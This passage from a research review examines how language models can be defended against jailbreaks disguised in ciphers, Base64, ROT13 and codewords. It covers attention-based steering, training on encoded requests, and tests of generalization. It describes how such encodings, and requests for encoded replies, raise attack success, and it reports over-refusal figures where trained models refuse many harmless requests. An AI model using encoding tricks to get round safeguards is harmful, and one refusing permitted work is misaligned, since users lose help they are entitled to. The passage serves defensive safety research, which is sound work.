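Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, avoid having to specify what harm looks like. When they plotted the representations of seven kinds of attack, the groups lay in different places and partly overlapped with harmless prompts. Such plots can't rule out a common direction, but they are a reason not to rely on one fixed boundary. The researchers instead measure how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens while it writes. If attention stays more spread out than it was at the end of the prompt, a running score $C_t$ rises, and the system multiplies one layer's changes to the most recent vectors by

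$$\omega_t = \max(-1,\ 1 - \beta C_t)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the response. If $\beta C_t$ is 0.3, the layer makes 70% of its usual change. Above 1, the change reverses direction.

On two of the three main models, this stopped at least 97% of attacks on average across the seven kinds, with low over-refusal. These averages don't show how well it handles redefined words. Dang and colleagues also warn that harmless replies can raise the score, which they treat as a control signal rather than a sign of harm. Decoding a cipher is unusual work for a model even when the message is harmless, so the method might interfere with legitimate tasks that use coded text. XSTest and similar collections can't test for this because their prompts are in plain language.

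### Adding ciphers and codewords to safety training

Developers can also train a model on disguised harmful requests. Suppose a developer encodes 1,000 harmful requests in Base64 or ROT13 and pairs each with a refusal. The model could learn either to decode each request and judge its meaning, or to refuse anything that looks like Base64 or ROT13. Both would reduce the training loss equally, because the data contains no harmless messages in those codes. Only a model that judges the decoded meaning would refuse harmful requests in a new code and still answer harmless ones.

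Training seems to carry over to some familiar codes. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* asked models to decode text in several ciphers. In the easier ciphers, a Claude model decoded 71% of harmless texts exactly but only 46% of harmful instructions. This suggests that the model often recognized the harm and refused, although some of these refusals may count as over-refusal, since the model was asked only to decode the instructions, not follow them. The protection is less reliable for codes taught in the prompt, as Handa and colleagues' comparison with Base64 showed.

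Training on coded prompts may also fail to cover coded replies. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) reports that, among requests the models had deciphered correctly, attacks that also asked for the reply in a shifted alphabet succeeded nearly twice as often as those that didn't. The form of the reply evidently affected whether the models refused, even though it doesn't change whether the request is harmful.

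Codewords are even harder to cover one by one, since almost any ordinary word will do. A model trained on examples that use "potato" as a codeword might just become more likely to refuse prompts containing that word. Developers could instead choose a new codeword or letter substitution at random for every training example. A model couldn't memorize every possible code, but it could still learn to refuse any prompt that sets one up.

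To prevent this, the training data needs to include harmless requests in the same codes. Xue and colleagues tested a similar remedy for plain text. They compared two sets of harmless training examples for an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, one of about 22,000 ordinary instructions and the other of 248 harmful requests rewritten to be harmless.

| | Before safety training | Ordinary instructions | Matched harmless requests |
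|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful SorryBench requests answered | 86% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal but didn't eliminate it, and the model answered somewhat more of the harmful requests. All of these figures come from keyword matching, so they are approximate. For redefinition, the matched examples would be harmless contracts, card games and translation exercises that use the same kinds of definitions and codes as the attacks.

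*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) proposes a faster way to respond to new disguised attacks. The model writes a safety guideline for the attack from a small set of examples, and is then trained to keep the resulting behavior without the guideline. The paper warns that a revised guideline can lead the model to broadly refuse harmless requests that resemble the attack.

To test whether training on codes has generalized, developers would need to leave some kinds of code out of the training data. They could train on letter substitutions and test on codewords whose meaning the prompt conveys through usage, or train on coded prompts and test on requests for coded replies. Either would be a harder test than a new key for a familiar letter substitution. The test should include both harmful and harmless requests.

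| Harmful requests in new codes | Harmless requests in new codes | What the model probably learned |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly refused | Mostly answered | To judge the restored meaning |
| Mostly refused | Mostly refused | To refuse coded text |
| Mostly answered | Mostly answered | To recognize only the codes in its training |

The table applies only to codes the model can read. Developers can check whether it can read a code by asking harmless questions with known answers, but they would have to repeat the test for each new model. Rivasseau's attack got only gibberish from Gemini 2.5, but Gemini 3 could communicate in the code, so testing the older model would not have shown how the newer one handles it.
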